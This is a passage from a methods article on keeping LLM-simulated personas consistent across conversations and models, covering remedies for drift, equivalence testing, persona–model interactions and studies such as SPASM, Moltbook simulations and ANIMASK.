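The simplest remedy is to send the persona again during the conversation. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt before some of the other speaker's messages. This worked best late in the conversation, while split-softmax worked better at the start. Repetition used up much of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and lowered the score on the knowledge test.

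*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several kinds of reminder on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played students with moderate or severe ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, 14 from each speaker. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms. Each reminder was shown to the persona for one reply and then removed from the conversation.

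Repeating the whole persona prompt reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt reduced it by 22–27%. Sending reminders only when the ratings showed drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

A third kind of reminder, written for the situation, reduced drift by 87%. A separate model compared the latest symptom ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. If the student had become too organised, for example, the model could write an instruction to show more distraction. This method requires regular judging and an extra model. The 87% figure may overstate the benefit, because the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges then scored. An instruction could raise the scores without making the student more convincing in other ways.

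This kind of reminder can also reverse a legitimate change of opinion. If Tom stops opposing the tax because he accepts that a rebate would cover his fuel bill, a monitor that tracks only his rating will prompt him to oppose it again. His prompt allows him to change his mind for a good reason, so the correction would make him less faithful to it. Repeating his whole prompt is safer in this respect because it includes the line about good reasons as well as his stance.

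### Showing the history from the persona's side

In a chat between two models, the same message can have two labels. Tom's message is labelled "assistant" for the model that wrote it and "user" for his neighbour's model, which receives it. If the software stores the whole conversation with one set of labels, a model may answer as the wrong speaker.

SPASM, the system by Luo and Laban, stores each message under the name of its speaker. Before a model replies, SPASM relabels the history so that the model's own messages are marked SELF and the other speaker's are marked PARTNER. The words and their order stay the same. The method requires no retraining or added reminders, so it adds very little overhead.

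Luo and Laban compared this relabelling with an ordinary labelled history, keeping the personas, models and decoding settings the same. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much it reduced drift in the personas' answers to questions about themselves.

| Subject of the answer | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerns | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Emotion | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
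| Motivation | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The experiment shows that the way software presents the history causes some of the drift, but the benefit of changing the presentation depends on the model and the question. For motivation, the benefit was substantial on GPT-4o-mini but not statistically significant on DeepSeek.

Relabelling had a larger effect on echoing, in which a speaker takes on the other's role, language or goals. Human raters found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with the ordinary history, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the new labels. The judge model still flagged 3–24% of the relabelled conversations, so the finding of no echoing depends on accepting the human ratings. Neither measure shows whether Tom would keep his stance, since he could accept his neighbour's argument while remaining clear about who he is.

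### Training for consistency

A more expensive option is to train the model to stay in character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a conversation partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a mental health condition. The researchers had already reminded the models to stay in role and regenerated replies that broke character, but inconsistencies remained, such as a persona from Wisconsin who said he had grown up in the Pacific Northwest.

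A judge model checked every line against the persona prompt. If $J(P, r_t)$ is 1 when line $r_t$ fits prompt $P$ and 0 when it contradicts it, the consistency of a conversation with $T$ lines from the persona is:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for consistent lines over whole conversations. The consistency score rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, and it stayed high in longer conversations. Training on example conversations alone helped less. These results show that the training caused the improvement in this model, but the researchers trained no other model.

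Models differed considerably before the training. Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama in open conversation (0.96 versus 0.62) but lower when playing a student (0.73 versus 0.82). The model that keeps one persona best may therefore do worse with another.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of view. This would be a serious problem for Tom, because the judge saw each line without the rest of the conversation. "All right, I could live with the tax" would read the same whether it followed a good argument or a bare request. Training could teach the model to hold the position even when the prompt allows a change.

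Training also requires powerful hardware and access to the model's weights. It changes the model the researcher wanted to study, so comparing a trained Llama with an untrained Claude would no longer compare two ordinary models with the same persona.

### How a remedy can widen the gap

A remedy can bring Tom closer to his assigned stance on every model and still widen the gap between models. Suppose he starts at 2 on the seven-point scale on two models and, without a reminder, drifts to 4 on both. If a reminder removes 75% of the drift on Model A but only 25% on Model B, he ends at 2.5 on Model A and 3.5 on Model B.

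| Tom's position | Model A | Model B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After ten turns, no reminder | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After ten turns, with the reminder | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

More generally, suppose Tom starts at the same position on both models and drifts by $D_A$ and $D_B$. If the remedy removes fractions $r_A$ and $r_B$ of the drift, the remaining gap is:

$$\left|(1-r_A)\,D_A - (1-r_B)\,D_B\right|$$

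The gap between the two models can grow when the remedy works better on the one that already drifts less, or when both drift equally and only one responds well. Something similar happened when Choi and colleagues added personas, which widened the difference between LLaMA and GPT-4o from two stable scores to at least four.

A remedy that completely stops drift on both models can still widen the gap between them if Tom's baseline stances differ. In the first farmer example, he started at 2 on Model A and 3 on Model B, and his positions matched after ten turns only because he had drifted to 3 on Model A. Without that drift, they would have stayed one point apart.

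Remedies don't always have this effect. Before Luo and Laban relabelled the history, human raters found echoing in 82% of conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, but in only 9% when Qwen-Plus played the persona and GPT-4o-mini replied. Relabelling closed the gap by cutting both rates to zero, whereas the reminders in the ADHD study left some drift.

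## How to design a test that separates the model from the persona

Suppose Tom, a farmer persona, opposes the carbon tax one point more strongly on Model B than on Model A. Model B may make every persona more hostile to the tax, or it may do this only to Tom, perhaps because it has a stronger stereotype of farmers. Repeating the test with Tom alone can't show which explanation is right, so the researcher also needs to test other personas on both models.

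### Three quantities

The invented scores below are averages over many runs, from 1 (firmly against the tax) to 5 (firmly for it).

| Persona | Model A | Model B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Opposer (Tom) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

If $\bar{x}_{pm}$ is the average stance of persona $p$ on model $m$, and there are $N$ personas, the researcher can calculate:

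- the model difference under one persona, $D_p = \bar{x}_{pA} - \bar{x}_{pB}$, which is 0.2 for the supporter and 1.0 for Tom
- the average difference over the set of personas, $\bar{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p D_p$, which is 0.6
- the persona–model interaction, $D_p - \bar{D}$, which is −0.4 for the supporter and +0.4 for Tom

The average difference of 0.6 describes neither persona well. An average difference can be zero even when no persona holds the same position on both models, for example if one persona is half a point more favourable to the tax on Model A than on Model B and another is half a point less favourable.

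A single reading of a persona's stance also depends on the topic, the wording and chance:

$$x = \mu + P_p + M_m + I_{pm} + T_t + W_w + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, $P_p$ is the effect of the persona, $M_m$ is the effect of the model, $I_{pm}$ is the interaction between persona and model, $T_t$ is the effect of the topic, $W_w$ is the effect of the wording, and $\varepsilon$ is the run error, which varies between runs of the same prompt.

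If the researcher tests only Tom, on one topic and with one wording, and averages out the run error, the difference between his two scores is:

$$D_{\text{Tom}} = (M_A - M_B) + (I_{\text{Tom},A} - I_{\text{Tom},B})$$

Tom's scores give only the sum of the model effect and the interaction, so a gap of 1.0 between the models could come entirely from either one or from any mixture of the two. Tom's own effect cancels out of the gap, and it can't be estimated from his scores without other personas to compare him with. With the supporter added, the difference between the models, averaged over both personas, estimates the model effect, and each persona's deviation from that average is the interaction. Both estimates apply only to the personas in the test, and adding a third could change them.

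### How a large persona share can hide a gap

The four averages in the table have a grand mean of 3.2. The personas' averages lie 1.3 above and below it, and the models' averages 0.3 above and below. Those two effects predict 4.8 for the supporter on Model A, but the score is 4.6, so the interaction is −0.2. It is also 0.2 in size, with one sign or the other, for the other three scores. To find each effect's share of the variance, the researcher squares these numbers:

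| Source | Size of effect | Squared | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | 1.3 | 1.69 | 92.9% |
| Model | 0.3 | 0.09 | 4.9% |
| Interaction | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.2% |

A paper could correctly report that the persona explains 93% of the variance and the interaction only 2%, even though Tom is mildly opposed on Model A and firmly opposed on Model B.

The persona's share is large because a supporter and an opponent are far apart. Suppose the researcher replaces them with two personas that are closer together, averaging 3.45 and 2.95, and the models still differ by 0.2 points on one persona and 1.0 on the other. The persona's share falls to 32%, the model's rises to 47% and the interaction's to 21%. So the dominant persona share that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues report for their ADHD personas doesn't show that the models gave those personas the same scores. Differences between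 models are easier to interpret when they are reported in points for each persona.

Studies that use models to predict real people's answers have a similar problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four datasets in which a model predicted people's answers from a description of each person. In all four, predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than using the model. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from predicting which questions get high answers, and the model's predictions captured little of how individuals differ.

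### Showing that two positions match

A non-significant difference between Tom's scores on two models does not show that he holds the same position on both. There may be no meaningful difference, or the data may be too few or too variable to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating such a result as proof of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. If Tom's scores differ by 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.79, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a difference of nearly 0.8 points.

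An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the positions are the same. The researcher decides in advance on a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to rule out differences at least that large. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.5, the researcher uses one test to try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is −0.5 or lower, and the other to try to reject the hypothesis that it is 0.5 or higher. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the positions can be treated as equivalent. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

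Suppose the difference is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.1. The 90% interval is 0.2 ± 1.645 × 0.1, or 0.04 to 0.36, which is inside the margin of 0.5. The difference is also twice its standard error, so it is significant at the 5% level. The two results are compatible because the models differ, but by less than the researcher decided would matter. The table compares this case with three others, using the same margin.

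| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.26 | No | Yes | Equivalent |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.36 | Yes | Yes | Different, but equivalent for this purpose |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.29 to 0.69 | No | No | Too little data |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.84 to 1.16 | Yes | No | Different |

Differences that are statistically significant but negligible do occur in real results. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, tested whether each model's accuracy in English was within 10 percentage points of its accuracy in Korean. All 12 models that scored well enough to include passed this equivalence test. In a check on three types of puzzle, four of the 12 models also showed a significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

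The margin should depend on what the researcher will do with the persona. A margin of 0.5 would be far too wide for detecting whether one model argues half a point more persuasively than another, because a half-point gap in Tom's baseline stance could account for the whole result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points for comparisons among eight models because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points away. It also ran the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

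A researcher who sets the equivalence margin after seeing the data can pick one that the result passes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models perform like the originals, committed in advance to a margin and to not treating a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

A narrow margin requires many runs. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number needed in each group:

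$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For tests at the 5% level and an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282. If Tom's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, a margin of 0.5 requires about 70 runs on each model, and a margin of 0.2 requires about 430. If the true difference is not quite zero, the researcher needs more runs.

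The researcher should run the test separately for each persona, because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average within the margin. In the first example, the supporter might pass with a margin of 0.5, but Tom would not.

### A protocol

1. Write the plan first. It should name the proposition, the personas, the models, the margin and the treatment of refusals and replies that contain no stance. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes how many choices researchers make when they simulate people, including the model, the temperature, other sampling settings and the amount of detail in the prompt. Someone who tries several combinations and reports one can find a match or a mismatch almost at will.

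2. Cross every persona with every model. The personas should include people on both sides and people in the middle, because personas at one extreme may match across models when moderate ones don't. A good set combines two life stories, such as Tom's and the climate campaigner's, with three stance lines: opposed, mixed feelings and in favour. This gives six personas and shows whether a model responds to the stance line differently when the speaker is a farmer. In a simulation where each persona can run on only one model at a time, the researcher can rotate the assignments between simulations, as Roytburg and Ippolito did.

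3. Add a condition with no persona, to measure each model's default stance. If the models are one point apart by default and still one point apart when they play Tom, the persona has not brought them closer together. Another useful condition keeps Tom's life story but drops his stance line, to show how much of his position the models infer from his being a farmer.

4. Reword the persona and the question, and give every model all of the versions. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, did this with personality questionnaires on 13 small open models. They used five personas, and tested five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instructions, the question and the symbols for the answers, such as 1–5 or A–E. Switching between equivalent prompts moved the distribution of answers by about half a point to one point on a five-point scale. On many questions,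 these changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instructions and Llama models to the answer symbols, so a test with one version of each could mistake the effect of a symbol for a difference between models.

A persona's effect on a model's answers under one wording may not be enough to predict its effect under another. Zhou and colleagues measured how much training had strengthened or weakened each persona attribute's effect, first with one set of prompts and then with reworded versions. In all six pairs of models tested, the pattern from the original prompts, adjusted only for overall size, predicted the new answers less well than a pattern fitted to the new wording. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares two models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by averaging the gap between them over all 16 combinations of four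 instruction wordings and four answer orders. A researcher could calculate the gap between Tom's two versions in the same way.

5. Repeat each combination of persona, model and wording. With a single run, the researcher can't tell an interaction from run error, since an unusual score for Tom on Model B could be either. Repetition can reveal that the interaction is large. Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which people had answered the same questions twice, and split each answer's deviation from the average into stable and random parts. The stable part made up 61.2% of the variance. Most of this (54.8 points) was specific to a person and a question, and only 6.4 points came from people who generally answered higher or lower than others.

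Each repeat has to be a new response from the model. When Anand (2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*) had judge models score the same replies several times, the software at first returned a stored copy of the earlier score in 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Logging an identifier for each response exposed the problem.

6. Measure the baseline stance before the conversation, in a separate copy that the persona won't see later. Otherwise, drift on one model could hide a gap that existed at the start.

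7. Hold the conversation partner and the judge fixed. The partner should be the same model with the same prompt, or a script, whichever model plays Tom. The software should also send every model the same text. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) compared simulated users on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On all three, personas who put comfort first were more satisfied with a home assistant than those who wanted shorter device running times. But the connections to the assistants and the way the software assembled some prompts differed between set-ups, so the study can't attribute the remaining differences to the models alone.

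The same judge, with the same instructions, should score the persona on every model. In ten-turn therapy sessions that judge models rated, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that constant differences between judges caused over ten times as much variance as either the scenario or the randomness of the replies. If one judge scored Tom on Model A and another scored him on Model B, the difference in his scores could come entirely from the judges. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions moved GPT-4o between first and third place among four models on a question-answering task, and Qwen3.6 Plus between first and last.

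A fixed judge can still favour particular models, and adding more questions or conversations doesn't reduce this bias. Anand estimates that, even with unlimited questions, a single judge could reliably detect only differences above 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark. His panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which raised these figures. A fixed panel, preferably with judges from different model families, is still safer than using one judge with more conversations.

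8. Record the exact model version, the date, the full prompt and the sampling settings. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues left each model on its provider's default settings to reflect ordinary use, and they acknowledge that their model effects therefore include the effects of those settings. Setting the same temperature everywhere removes one difference, though the same number need not produce the same amount of variation on every model.

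More runs can't make up for too few wordings. Suppose the gap between Tom's two versions varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4. With five wordings, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.18, even if the researcher runs each wording a thousand times. Treating all 5,000 runs as independent would give a much narrower interval, and the researcher could conclude that the two positions are equivalent only because those five wordings happened to produce a small gap.

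### Whether it is still the same person

A persona prompt only partly describes a person, and the model fills in the rest as it goes along. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, show that this can undermine an experiment even when every condition uses the same persona and model. They simulated people from only an age and a sex, showed them one of two statements about border security, and asked how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In a real experiment, the statement could change a person's answer but not their race. Simulated people, however, have no fixed race unless the prompt gives them one. A model that reads a statement in favour of tighter borders may fill in the traits of someone likely to encounter such statements, in which case the two conditions contain different people.

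To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked about attributes that the statement should not change, including race, citizenship and political party. Statisticians call these negative control outcomes. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation. For each persona, they then compared the answers in the two conditions using the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\left|P(z \mid \text{condition 1}) - P(z \mid \text{condition 2})\right|$$

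If a simulated woman of 45 is a Republican in 70% of runs after one statement and 50% after the other, and a Democrat in the rest, the distance is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of zero means the attribute has the same distribution in both conditions.

The distances were substantial on most of the six models tested, which included Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Similar shifts appeared when simulated users talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models hardly shifted. Lin and colleagues suspect that these models are worse at inferring a person from context, so a low distance doesn't necessarily mean a better simulation.

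Adding details to the persona often helped, but the choice of details mattered. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the distance on some models. The distance fell after the researchers added religion and then answers closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the book and film conversations, extra details made little difference on gpt-oss-20b.

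With few runs, the distance will be above zero by chance, and a researcher can see by how much by comparing two batches of runs from the same condition. A control attribute unrelated to the opinion under study may stay stable while more relevant attributes change, but a closely related one might change for a legitimate reason. For example, Lin and colleagues also used views on the priority of climate change as a control, but a real person who has just read about border security might rank other problems lower.

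*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) describes a similar problem with simulated shoppers. When Gui and Toubia raised the price of a product, the shoppers also reported having paid more for it last time. Their purchases first rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas real people simply bought less. Gui and Toubia warn that adding details to the prompt makes those details unnaturally important to the decision. If a researcher adds that Tom has a bank loan so that his debts are the same on every model, Tom may start arguing mainly about his debts.

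Lin and colleagues compared two treatments on the same model and did not compare one persona on two models, so applying their check to a change of model is an inference, though a plausible one. Tom's prompt gives his age, job and schooling, but not his political party, the size of his farm or whether he believes the climate is changing. One model might make him a sceptic with a large farm and another a struggling smallholder who accepts the science. The researcher can ask about these attributes in separate copies of the conversation. Asking there about a few attributes that the prompt does state would also catch failures such as the wrongly reported age groups in the *MatrAIx* study.

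In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a statement that changes someone's race is an error. Tom, however, never had a political party, so two models that give him different ones have both followed the prompt, but they are no longer playing the same farmer. This difference is a finding in a study of how models imagine farmers, but a confound in a study of how well they argue on behalf of the same person, even if both versions of Tom give the tax a score of 2.

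### Equal prompts or equal baselines

If Tom scores 2.4 on Model A and 1.4 on Model B, the researcher can keep the same prompt on both models and report the gap, or change the prompt on one model until the scores match. On Model B, for example, "You oppose the introduction of a carbon tax" might become "You have some doubts about a carbon tax".

Using the same prompt shows how each model responds to the same instructions, but that prompt may suit one model better than another. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared personas built from demographics with personas primed for the situation. The primed personas raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's by 6.6, so the choice of prompt influenced which model looked better.

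There is a similar dispute about tests of ability. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) compared five models on eight tasks, first with one prompt for all and then with a prompt tuned for each model. The two rankings were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.23. They recommend tuning when choosing the best model for an application, since a company would tune the prompt anyway. A shared prompt suits a test of how well models handle the same instructions.

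For Tom, the researcher would tune the prompt to produce a particular stance rather than the highest score. They could write a graded series of stance lines, measure the baseline for each line on every model, and choose the line closest to 2 for each model. They should then check the match on new runs with new question wordings, because the chosen line may have come closest partly by luck. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, similarly calibrated three small models for seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, though they adjusted the models' activations instead of their prompts. They requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 for each trait. On new questions, the averages missed the requested scores by 4.7 to 6.2 points. However, Llama could produce only 22 of the 28 requested scores, Qwen 20 and Gemma 14. Some of Tom's positions might likewise be impossible to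 reach on a particular model. An update to the model would also require a new calibration.

Matching the baselines means using different prompts on the two models. If Tom's prompt has "some doubts" about the tax on Model B and "opposes" on Model A, he may start at the same position on both and still give way sooner on Model B, because doubts sound easier to change than opposition. The researcher could then mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the models. Running both stance lines on both models helps to separate these effects. If Tom gives way sooner on Model B with either line, the wording alone can't explain it, although his starting positions will differ in some of these comparisons.

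Every model should also get the same amount of tuning. In *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which tests embedding models, giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change the ranking.

To keep both the prompt and the baseline equal, a researcher can test many personas with identical text and use only those whose scores on the two models match within the margin on fresh runs. This avoids tuning, but the results then apply only to personas on which the models already agree. Tom would be excluded because his scores on the two models differ by a point.

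## Experiments that swap the model or remove the persona

Two large experiments have carried out parts of such a test, though neither measured opinions. Roytburg and Ippolito gave the same personas to different models, then counted comments and analysed wording. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the same model but removed the persona, and classified characters' actions.

### Rotating personas among five models

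Roytburg and Ippolito took their personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each prompt contained an agent's name, its short biography and up to five of its old posts. Five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters played these personas on a simulated social network. In each of 100 steps, about 30% of the agents saw a selection of posts and could read them, comment on them or write their own.

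The researchers divided the personas into equal groups, one for each model in the network, and swapped the groups between runs. In a two-model network, for example, gpt-oss-20b might play personas 1–10 and Magistral-Small personas 11–20 in one run, then the reverse in another. This kept any model from having an advantage just because it played the more interesting personas. There were 100 runs with two models, 90 with three and 24 with four.

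The network also temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting if they had written much more than their share of the posts. Without this rule, GLM-4 wrote 74–83% of all posts in test runs. In a test with three models, GLM-4 also replaced gpt-oss as the model with the most comments. So the ranking of the models depended partly on the network's rules.

The table shows how much of the variance in comments per post the persona and the model each explained.

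| Models in the network | Persona | Model | Persona, cross-validated | Model, cross-validated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 8.6% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Three | 7.0% | 15.6% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Four | 5.6% | 31.7% | −7.0% | 31.6% |

The first two columns of percentages show how well a regression fits the data used to build it. This favours the persona, because the regression can fit a separate number for each of 43 personas but only for a few models. For the cross-validated figures, Roytburg and Ippolito put the comments in each run on a common scale, built the regression on four fifths of the data and predicted the rest. A negative figure means the prediction was worse than guessing the average. By this stricter test, the model clearly mattered more than the persona in networks of three or four models, but not in networks of two.

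Most of the effect in the four-model networks came from one model. Whether gpt-oss played an agent explained 28.8% of the variance by itself, nearly as much as which of the four models played it. The rise from 10.2% to 31.7% is therefore harder to interpret, since gpt-oss took part in all of the four-model runs but only about half of the others. Its presence probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because its posts drew 48% more comments than random mixing would predict in three-model networks and 93% more in four-model networks.

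As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis without each of the five models in turn, leaving out every run that contained it. They did this for networks of two and of three. The model still explained more than the persona in seven of the ten checks. The persona explained more in networks of two without Qwen (12.4% against 6.2%) or GLM-4 (13.3% against 2.3%), and slightly more in networks of three without gpt-oss (9.8% against 9.3%). Roytburg and Ippolito stress that "model selection" explained more than the persona in every check, but this measure also includes which other models were in the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the model playing the persona.

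The same check is impossible for the 24 four-model runs, because they all used the same four models. But the researchers also tried other sets of four, and gpt-oss led in 58 of 63 runs overall.

The models seem to have attracted comments through what they wrote. Posts by gpt-oss were unusually long, and adjusting for length roughly halved its lead in the four-model networks. Once the regression included length and style, neither the model nor the persona added more than about 1%.

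### Recognising the model and the persona from the text

Roytburg and Ippolito also trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. It identified the model that wrote a text with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33%. These figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would be right about 20% of the time for five models and 2.3% for 43 personas. The classifier still identified the model with 90% accuracy for personas absent from its training data. Phrases such as "beautifully captures" distinguished GLM-4 from the other models regardless of its persona.

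The persona became much easier to recognise when the researchers pooled all of an agent's posts and used embeddings that represent meaning. A classifier then identified the persona with 83% accuracy and the model with 79%. With embeddings designed to represent style, accuracy was 22% for the persona and 76% for the model. The persona thus seems to have mainly influenced what the agents wrote about, while the model mainly influenced how they wrote.

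The number of comments a persona gets and the wording of its posts don't measure its stance. Tom could oppose the carbon tax equally firmly on two models and get twice as many comments on one of them because that model writes longer posts. The Moltbook personas had no assigned stance, so the study couldn't test whether the models kept to one. Larger models might differ less from each other, or differ in other ways.

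Swapping the model shows that the result depends partly on the model, but not whether the persona contributed. Perhaps gpt-oss would have attracted as many comments without a persona, but the study didn't test this. The same problem affects *Emergence World* (2026), which simulated societies of agents and found that identical roles and starting conditions led to anything from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. Zhang and colleagues cite this as an example of how the underlying model changes collective outcomes. The models may have played the roles differently, or they may have behaved differently whatever their roles.

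### Removing the persona at each decision

*ANIMASK* compares how a model acts with a character's persona and without it. Zhang and colleagues used 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that the tested models hadn't memorised them. They stopped each story 50–70% of the way through and had a model write the main characters' personas from the text up to that point. The personas covered traits, ways of speaking, relationships, secrets and aims. Six models then each continued every story, for a total of 240 replays. In each replay, one model played all the main characters, while a fixed set of other models simulated the world around them.

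A judge model picked out 3,846 moments when a character made a choice with consequences. At each, Zhang and colleagues replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the same model choose again. The character kept its name, location, factual memories and the story so far, but lost its traits, relationships and aims.

The judge placed each action on a scale of five steps:

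- yield: give way or drop a plan
- hold: wait or avoid acting
- press: pursue a goal by ordinary means
- oppose: openly refuse, accuse or challenge someone
- cross: use force, threats, theft or deception, or break a rule

The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and named the step the persona called for. It could add a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supported it. Let $I_d$ be the steps that fit the persona at decision $d$, $y_d$ the step the character took, and $y_d^0$ the step the model took without the persona. Then:

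$$\text{adherence} = \Pr[y_d \in I_d], \qquad \text{efficacy} = \Pr[y_d \in I_d,\ y_d^0 \neq y_d]$$

Adherence is the share of decisions in which the action fits the persona. Efficacy is the share in which the action fits and the model did something else without the persona. Every decision falls into one of four groups:

| | Action fits the persona | Action doesn't fit the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
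| Same step without the persona | Followed but not needed | Overridden by the default |
| Different step without the persona | Effective | Neither |

In one story played by GPT-5.5, a persona changed how the character Caspar responded to an order. He and Nell are restorers who want to collect their pay and leave the manor of Lady Isolde, who won't let them go. Isolde ordered the two into separate rooms. Caspar's persona puts loyalty to an endangered companion above his own comfort, which calls for opposing the order, and with the persona he refused to leave Nell. Without it, he went towards his room as directed and looked for exits on the way, which the judge classed as pressing.

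Isolde's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Claude Sonnet 5, playing Isolde, affirmed this priority in every interview. But when the persona called for a forceful act, Claude switched to a more cautious one, as it also did without the persona.

### What the personas changed

The table covers the 2,824 decisions by characters who could still describe their personas accurately in interviews, and gives the percentage in each group. The first and last percentage columns were calculated by subtraction from the published figures, so they may be off by a point.

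| Model | Followed but not needed | Effective | Overridden | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Adherence, the sum of the first two columns of percentages, was 80–86%, largely because the model's action without the persona already fitted it in about three-quarters of decisions. In the remaining decisions, five of the models followed the persona 54–68% of the time, and Gemini followed it 36% of the time. Gemini's efficacy was low both because its default action fitted the personas more often and because it followed the persona less often when the two conflicted.

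The defaults fitted so often partly because the scale is coarse. "Press" was the step that fitted the persona in 53% of decisions, and it covers asking, bargaining, cooperating and much else. A persona could change what a character asked for, and from whom, without changing the step on the scale.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. In their results, the default was weaker than what the persona called for at one decision in six and stronger at one in ten. Characters fell short 20% of the time when the persona called for crossing a line, compared with 3% when it called for pressing. However, "cross" is the top of the scale, so any miss there has to fall short. Characters also followed calls to cross a line more often (80%) than calls to hold (69%) or yield (67%). The models may be cautious, but these figures don't show a firm limit on how far characters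 will go.

The story endings also show some evidence of caution. The authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often, the characters kept their aims, avoided anything irreversible and waited. When GPT-5.5 replayed the stories without personas, the conflicts ended even further from resolution, so the personas probably didn't cause the stalling. The researchers didn't try replacing the models that ran the world, so those models may have contributed to it.

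The interviews took place at five points in each replay, in separate copies of the conversation. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and did not typically decline over time. But characters who described their traits more accurately did not have more effective personas. The rank correlation between trait accuracy and persona effectiveness ranged from −0.22 to +0.09 across the six models. Most scores were near the top, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, Tom could similarly tell a researcher that he firmly opposes the tax and then act much as the model would without his prompt.

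A stronger response to personas isn't always better, because a persona can change an answer in the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's and found that the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas sometimes matched people's answers less closely.

### When the model already holds the assigned stance

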